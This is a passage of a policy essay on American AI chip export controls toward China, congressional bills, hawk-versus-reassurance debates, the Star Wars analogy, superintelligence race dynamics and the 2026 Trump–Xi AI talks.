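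The package would give Pottinger some of what he asked for. He had complained that Dutch and Japanese companies could still sell and service machines in China in ways that American companies could not. The MATCH Act addresses this, although negotiators softened it after the Dutch government objected. Companies such as ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print circuits on chips, would need American permission to service restricted machines in China but would not face an outright ban.

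The AI OVERWATCH Act would not reverse the H200 decision. Congress could try to block individual licenses, but if it had to pass a joint resolution, as it does to stop an arms sale, the president could veto it. The ban on more powerful chips would be firmer while it lasted, so a president could not trade Blackwell chips away at a summit. But Chinese leaders would know that the ban was guaranteed for only 18 months, and they might reasonably decide to wait.

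### Hawley's decoupling bill

Hawley introduced the most sweeping of these proposals in January 2025, just after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable AI model that sent American technology stocks down. *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* (2025), from his office, describes a bill that would ban Americans from importing AI technology from China or exporting it there. It would also ban American companies from doing AI research in China or with Chinese companies, and from investing in Chinese AI development. The bill's criminal penalties for illegal trade come from existing export-control law, which allows up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine.

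He argued that every dollar and piece of data that reached Chinese AI would eventually be used against the United States. The bill would have banned the H200 sales that began a year later. It would also have kept Chinese technology out of the United States, going well beyond Pottinger's proposals, which concern American technology that reaches China.

A critique in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, argued that the bill would harm American research. The import ban is the easiest part to fault, because DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download, and American researchers study them to learn how a rival gets good results from limited compute. A ban would make it harder for Americans to learn from DeepSeek without reducing what the company knows. The limits on joint research are harder to judge, because what each side gains depends on the project. Congress had not passed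 the bill by December 2026, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January.

Hawley has since said much more about American technology companies. In a September 2025 speech, he listed defeating China among the promises that AI's boosters make. *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It* (Hawley 2026), an op-ed published in June, does not mention China. He writes about workers who may lose their jobs, families who may pay for data centers through their electric bills, and a 16-year-old whose parents say that ChatGPT coached him toward suicide. In his view, AI's most dangerous frontier is "not the boardroom or the battlefield" but a child's bedroom.

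His two positions are compatible, since someone who distrusts both Beijing and Silicon Valley can want to keep American technology from China and also regulate the American companies. But his support for regulation puts him at odds with Republicans who think the way to beat China is to leave those companies alone.

### Whether safety rules would cost the lead

In September 2025 Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would create a testing program in the Energy Department and forbid developers to deploy the most advanced AI systems unless they took part. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. The program would test for signs that a system could escape human control or that an adversary could use it as a weapon. The senators pressed for a vote in September 2026, but the bill had not become law by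 early December.

Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, has argued that the United States will beat China by out-innovating it, and that European-style regulation would get in the way. Supporters of a ten-year freeze on state AI laws made a similar argument in 2025. Hawley opposed the freeze, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill.

How much a testing rule would shrink the American lead depends on whether it delays only releases or development too. Suppose, for illustration, that American companies are six months ahead and that each new model must wait one month for tests. The lead in released models would fall to five months and stay there, because the companies could keep training the next model while officials tested the last one. The loss would grow with each model only if testing slowed development, for instance by taking researchers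 away from their work or by stopping a company from using a new model to help build its successor.

Opponents have a stronger point about uncertainty. A one-month review can stretch to six months if officials are short of staff or afraid of approving something dangerous, and companies may invest less if they cannot predict the wait. But a test that found a serious flaw before release could prevent an accident that would set American AI back much further than a delay would. Chinese companies face government checks too, as China has required security assessments for many public AI services since 2023.

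Technology companies have cited the AI race to oppose both chip restrictions and safety rules. Trade groups said the chip bills would hand AI supremacy to competitors, and opponents of safety rules make much the same argument. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, disagrees about the chips and says the United States should not sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. Each position fits a commercial interest, because Nvidia wants Chinese customers and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers. Either company's predictions about who would win the race therefore deserve some caution.

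## Whether firmness restrains China or drives it on

Keeping chips from China can weaken it without changing what its leaders believe. Some hawks also think American firmness makes those leaders behave better. Pottinger argued this most fully in 2024 with Mike Gallagher, a Republican congressman from Wisconsin who had chaired the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party.

### Victory or management

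In the *Foreign Affairs* essay "No Substitute for Victory", Gallagher and Pottinger (2024) praised President Biden's chip controls and alliances but accused him of giving up long-term victory for a short-term thaw. They thought his policy of managed competition would produce only complacency. A month later, in the Washington Post op-ed *The high cost of failing to contain China* (2024), they added that the policy "signals weakness to Beijing", which is about as close as the hawks come to using the language of signaling.

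In their essay, Pottinger and Gallagher defined victory as China's rulers giving up on prevailing over the United States in a hot or cold war, and the Chinese people feeling inspired to explore other forms of government. They proposed raising defense spending from about 3 percent of GDP to 4 or 5 percent, spending an extra $20 billion a year for five years to deter an attack on Taiwan, and extending export bans like those on chips to quantum computing and biotechnology. These steps would mostly change the balance of strength, but Pottinger and Gallagher also wanted American officials to speak more bluntly, because they thought silence would convince the Chinese Communist Party that the United States was retreating. They would hold intensive talks only when both governments recognized American strength.

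Their evidence that conciliation fails rests partly on the order of events. Biden sent five cabinet-level officials to China between May and August 2023. After Hamas attacked Israel that October, Beijing spread anti-American propaganda and gave Hamas diplomatic cover, and the authors concluded that Xi had taken the visits for weakness. But Biden also tightened chip controls that year, and Chinese officials may have been responding to the visits, the controls, or neither. A better example is Biden's warning to Xi in March 2022 not to give Russia material support for its war in Ukraine. China sent semiconductors and drones anyway and met little resistance. This supports enforcing threats but gives little reason to avoid talks.

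*Foreign Affairs* printed three replies and the authors' answer in *What Does America Want From China?*, by Doshi, Weiss and colleagues. Rush Doshi, who had worked on China at Biden's National Security Council, warned of runaway escalation. If Chinese leaders concluded that Washington wanted total victory, he wrote, they would have little reason to hold back, and the confrontation might come before the United States had rebuilt its arms industry. He also doubted that the end of communist rule would make China gentler, since communist rule in Russia had eventually been followed by Vladimir Putin's. Doshi favored "tactical reassurance", explaining particular American actions face to face so that Beijing did not imagine worse ones. He thought this was compatible with pressure, and noted that Biden had put more Chinese companies on export blacklists than Trump had in his first term.

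Jessica Chen Weiss, a political scientist, and James Steinberg, a former deputy secretary of state, thought outside pressure was as likely to strengthen authoritarian rule as to weaken it. They also asked why nuclear-armed leaders facing defeat would simply give up.

Pottinger and Gallagher answered that Marxist-Leninist dictatorships are most dangerous when they feel secure: "the more comfortable they are, the more aggressive they become." They took the idea from Richard Pipes, a historian on Reagan's staff, who had argued in 1984 that only failure, and worry about its ability to govern, would make the Soviet regime less aggressive. Because they apply the rule only to communist governments, it does not cover the best-known counterexample, Japan's decision to attack the United States in 1941 after Washington cut off its oil. SCSP, which also takes a hard line on China, has warned that economic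 strain could make Beijing more aggressive.

The third critic, Paul Heer, a former American intelligence officer, suggested that Beijing's ideological campaign against the West was partly a response to American talk of an existential struggle. Pottinger and Gallagher answered by citing a book in which Doshi wrote that Chinese leaders saw an existential threat even when American policy toward them was largely welcoming. This is their strongest point, because if Beijing expects hostility whatever Washington does, reassurance is wasted and firmness does little extra harm. But the same belief also makes threats less useful, for the reason Schelling gave.

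### What Star Wars did to the Soviets

Pottinger invoked Reagan again in his 2026 testimony, telling Congress that the chip race could be another "Star Wars" moment. Star Wars was the nickname of the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research program Reagan announced in 1983 to find ways of shooting down Soviet missiles, partly from space.

The program did alarm Soviet leaders. They made it a central issue at the 1985 and 1986 summits, and in Reykjavik in 1986 they withdrew far-reaching offers on nuclear weapons when Reagan would not limit the program. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* (2017) traces the Soviet response using the papers of Vitalii Kataev, an adviser to the party official in charge of the Soviet defense industry.

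At first the Soviets imitated the Americans. In July 1985 the government approved two large research programs, one for ground-based missile defenses and one for space-based defenses and anti-satellite weapons. Soviet arms makers were delighted. Most of their projects predated the American program, but presenting them as an answer to Reagan made them easier to fund.

After Reykjavik the Soviets found they could defeat an American missile shield more cheaply than they could build their own. They could use missiles that burned out sooner or spun to spread the heat of a laser, decoys, and weapons that attacked American satellites. Most of these measures relied on proven technology, and many never went beyond contingency plans. Once Soviet leaders trusted these plans, they stopped insisting on limits to Star Wars and signed a treaty in 1987 to eliminate intermediate-range missiles.

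Podvig concluded that Star Wars had obstructed arms control and emboldened Soviet hardliners, and that the Soviet response probably did not measurably strain the economy. Some of the weapons developed in that response outlasted the Soviet Union. In 1990, Soviet engineers flew a gliding warhead designed to evade American defenses, and Russia tested it again in 2004 in response to a new American defense plan.

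Some historians still credit Star Wars with convincing Soviet leaders that they could not sustain another technological race. Gerold Yonas, the program's first chief scientist, also believed it played some role in ending the Cold War, according to the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*. Kataev's papers cannot rule this out, because they are better evidence of weapons programs than of the Politburo's private doubts. But they are evidence against the idea that alarm in Moscow led directly to restraint.

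Chip controls differ from Star Wars in ways that both strengthen and weaken Pottinger's argument. The Soviets could counter the planned missile shield with cheap decoys, but China has no equally cheap substitute for advanced chip factories, so the controls should constrain it more than Star Wars constrained the Soviets. But China also has less reason to regret the expense of its response, because a domestic chip industry could supply cars, phones and robots even if it never caught up with Nvidia, while anti-satellite weapons were of little use to the Soviet economy. Reagan also eventually negotiated with Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted to cut arms. Pottinger and Gallagher do not think Xi is that kind of leader and would wait for a successor who is.

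### Desperation or mobilization

Pottinger already sees deep frustration, "even desperation", in Beijing's statements and spending on AI and chips. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo to "face up to the gap" in core AI technologies, and in October he called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips. In December China set aside nearly $70 billion in chip subsidies, on top of an estimated $145 billion since 2014.

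Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, testified in April before the committee that Gallagher had once chaired. He said China had wanted its own chip industry for decades, but American policy put the effort "into high gear". The first Trump administration cut Huawei off from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China. Biden's controls of 2022 and 2023 then restricted China's access to AI chips and the tools for making them.

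Chinese companies supplied 41 percent of the AI chips sold in China in 2025. Before 2023, Nvidia alone had at least 90 percent of that market. The change makes China's progress look greater than it is, because export controls removed much of the foreign competition. Without ASML's best machines, Chinese factories have to print fine circuits in several passes on older equipment, which ruins more chips and raises costs. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of such a machine, but Chan thought commercial use was probably years away.

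Chan agreed with the hawks that export controls had slowed Chinese AI in the near term, though they were not the only cause. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone, so China would probably have lagged in compute even without the controls. Chan thought the controls might speed up the development of China's chip industry over the longer term.

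Whether that bargain is worth making depends on when the most important advances in AI arrive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that controls cut China's computing power today from 100 units to 40, but that the push for domestic chips raises its annual growth from 50 percent to 80 percent. China reaches the level it would have had without controls after *t* years, where

40 × 1.8ᵗ = 100 × 1.5ᵗ

so *t* = ln 2.5 ÷ ln 1.2, or about five years. Until then the controls leave China weaker, and afterward they leave it stronger. A hawk who expects superintelligence within five years should like this trade, and one who expects it in fifteen should not. Nobody knows the real growth rates, and China might never grow faster under controls if it cannot replace the machines it lacks.

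Chan also said that Chinese policymakers were not trying to achieve AGI but wanted to use AI in factories, hospitals and robots. If so, American officials who talk of an AGI race are describing a race that Beijing has not joined, and they might persuade it to join. But Chinese companies have become more ambitious. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that leaders of Chinese laboratories now talk openly about AI that improves itself, and that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Chan may still be right about the government, which does not necessarily share the companies' goals.

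Pottinger and Chan disagree mainly about how to describe the facts. A government can be desperate and determined at the same time, and both men expect China to keep spending. The subsidies therefore suggest that the controls hurt, but so far the controls have not made Beijing give up on advanced chips. Chip spending does not show whether the controls make Beijing more cautious elsewhere, for instance over Taiwan.

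### How one act sends two messages

When Washington refuses to sell chips to China, it suggests resolve by giving up revenue, but it also suggests hostility because the refusal hurts China. Chinese leaders have to judge both how much the United States will endure and how far its aims go.

Suppose they initially consider four kinds of American government equally likely, and that each kind would impose chip controls with the invented probability in the table.

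| American government | Belief before | Chance it would impose controls | Belief after it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolute, with limited aims | 25% | 60% | 30% |
| Resolute, and wants to dominate China | 25% | 90% | 45% |
| Irresolute, with limited aims | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Irresolute, but wants to dominate China | 25% | 40% | 20% |

Bayes' rule gives the last column, which is the product of the first two figures in each row divided by the sum of those products (50 percent). The controls raise Beijing's belief that the United States is resolute from 50 to 75 percent, as hawks would hope. They also raise its belief that the United States wants to dominate China from 50 to 65 percent, as Doshi feared.

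Washington could limit the second effect by also doing something that a government bent on domination would refuse to do, such as publishing the conditions for lifting the controls. Pottinger has reason to object, because he wants guardrails that no president can bargain away. But Washington cannot use the controls to reward good behavior if nobody can lift them.

The purpose of the controls matters too. Chan named two goals of current policy, keeping American technology from China's military and preserving the lead of the best American models. American diplomats could present the first as a limited aim, but the second is harder to present that way because it requires China to stay behind for as long as the policy lasts.

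### Winning a race to superintelligence

Pottinger and Gallagher took their idea of victory from the Cold War, in which one side eventually gave up. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon AI official, doubts that a race to superintelligence can end that way. He told the same House committee in June 2025 that the United States was in two races with China. The first is for commercial, military and geopolitical advantage, and he wants America to win it. The second is toward superintelligence, which he said "cannot be won – only survived", because such a system could devastate the world if it fell into the wrong hands or lacked safeguards. He proposed competing hard in the first race while opening narrow talks with China about the second. Those talks might lead to a treaty if the two sides could verify it.

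Both races depend on the same chips, data centers and researchers, so a Chinese intelligence officer who saw a huge new American computing cluster could not easily tell which race it was for.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argued that a country making an all-out bid for AI dominance should expect sabotage, because its rivals would fear that it would either succeed and dominate them or lose control of what it built. The rivals could spy on the project, use covert cyberattacks to spoil its training runs and, in the extreme, bomb its data centers. The three called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

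None of them is a dove. Schmidt had chaired the National Security Commission on AI, and the paper supports chip controls and more chip manufacturing in the United States, but it objects to a bid for a monopoly.

The threat of sabotage deters such a bid only if rivals can detect the bid in time and do enough damage to set it back. A country that pulled ahead gradually might never give them a clear moment to act, and one that dispersed or hid its computing would be harder to stop. A government that feared losing its chance to act might also attack too early, on weak evidence.

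Hawks can accept these dangers and still make a good case for getting ahead first. Pottinger and Gallagher point out that Reagan built up American strength before his unusually productive dealings with Moscow. Their argument would imply that China will accept inspections and limits on superintelligence only when it no longer expects to win without them. Chip controls would also make it harder for China to race to superintelligence in secret. A long lead would give American companies time for safety work, because a company two years ahead can pause for six months without being overtaken.

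The weakness of this case is that Washington would have to stop when it seemed closest to winning. American companies also race one another, so a long lead over China would not guarantee that any of them slowed down. Chinese leaders would also have to believe in advance that the United States would negotiate. Otherwise they would have strong reason to sabotage the lead while they still could.

### The talks of 2026

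Trump and Xi discussed AI at a summit in May 2026, and officials then planned a dialogue on the subject. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described it as the first under the Trump administration. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank, advised Washington to use Xi's September visit to check on earlier promises and to avoid strategic concessions. Weiss saw Trump's interest in deals as a chance for a more sensible policy, according to Foreign Affairs' *What Does China Want?* (2026).

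At the September summit in Washington, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, and to open a channel for handling AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump said the next day that they had agreed on "joint guardrails". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A week later, neither side had explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

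Just before the Shenzhen meeting, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that advanced AI might pursue aims people never intended and threaten humanity's survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, jacquesthibs reports. In September China had rejected American fears of extinction as "fearmongering", according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). But the *Qiushi* article does not call for slowing AI development and may not reflect a change in policy.

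A hawk could credit American pressure for the talks, since they followed years of chip controls. Washington tightened its limits on AI chip exports shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Xi met Trump anyway, so new pressure does not always end cooperation. But Trump had also opened H200 sales, kept a trade truce and discussed tariff cuts, so someone who favors reassurance could credit those steps for the talks. Chinese leaders may also have grown more worried about AI because the technology became more powerful, whatever Washington did.

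Chinese commentary supports both sides. Asia Times (2026) reports that before the September summit, state media and commentators said Washington had asked for talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. Pottinger and Gallagher would expect Beijing to interpret conciliation this way. Yet the same commentators said that more American restrictions would only push Chinese companies toward self-sufficiency, much as Chan had told Congress. Six days before Xi's visit, the Global Times commentary *China-US collaboration in AI not an option but an imperative* (2026) took a friendlier line. State media change their tone to suit the diplomatic calendar, so they are a poor guide to what Xi believes.

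The agreements have so far required each side to give up very little. Beijing would give much better evidence of restraint if it used the new channel to disclose a serious AI accident, or if it let foreign inspectors check a large training run. Even then, outsiders would need to know whether it had acted because of American pressure, American reassurance or its own fear of the technology.
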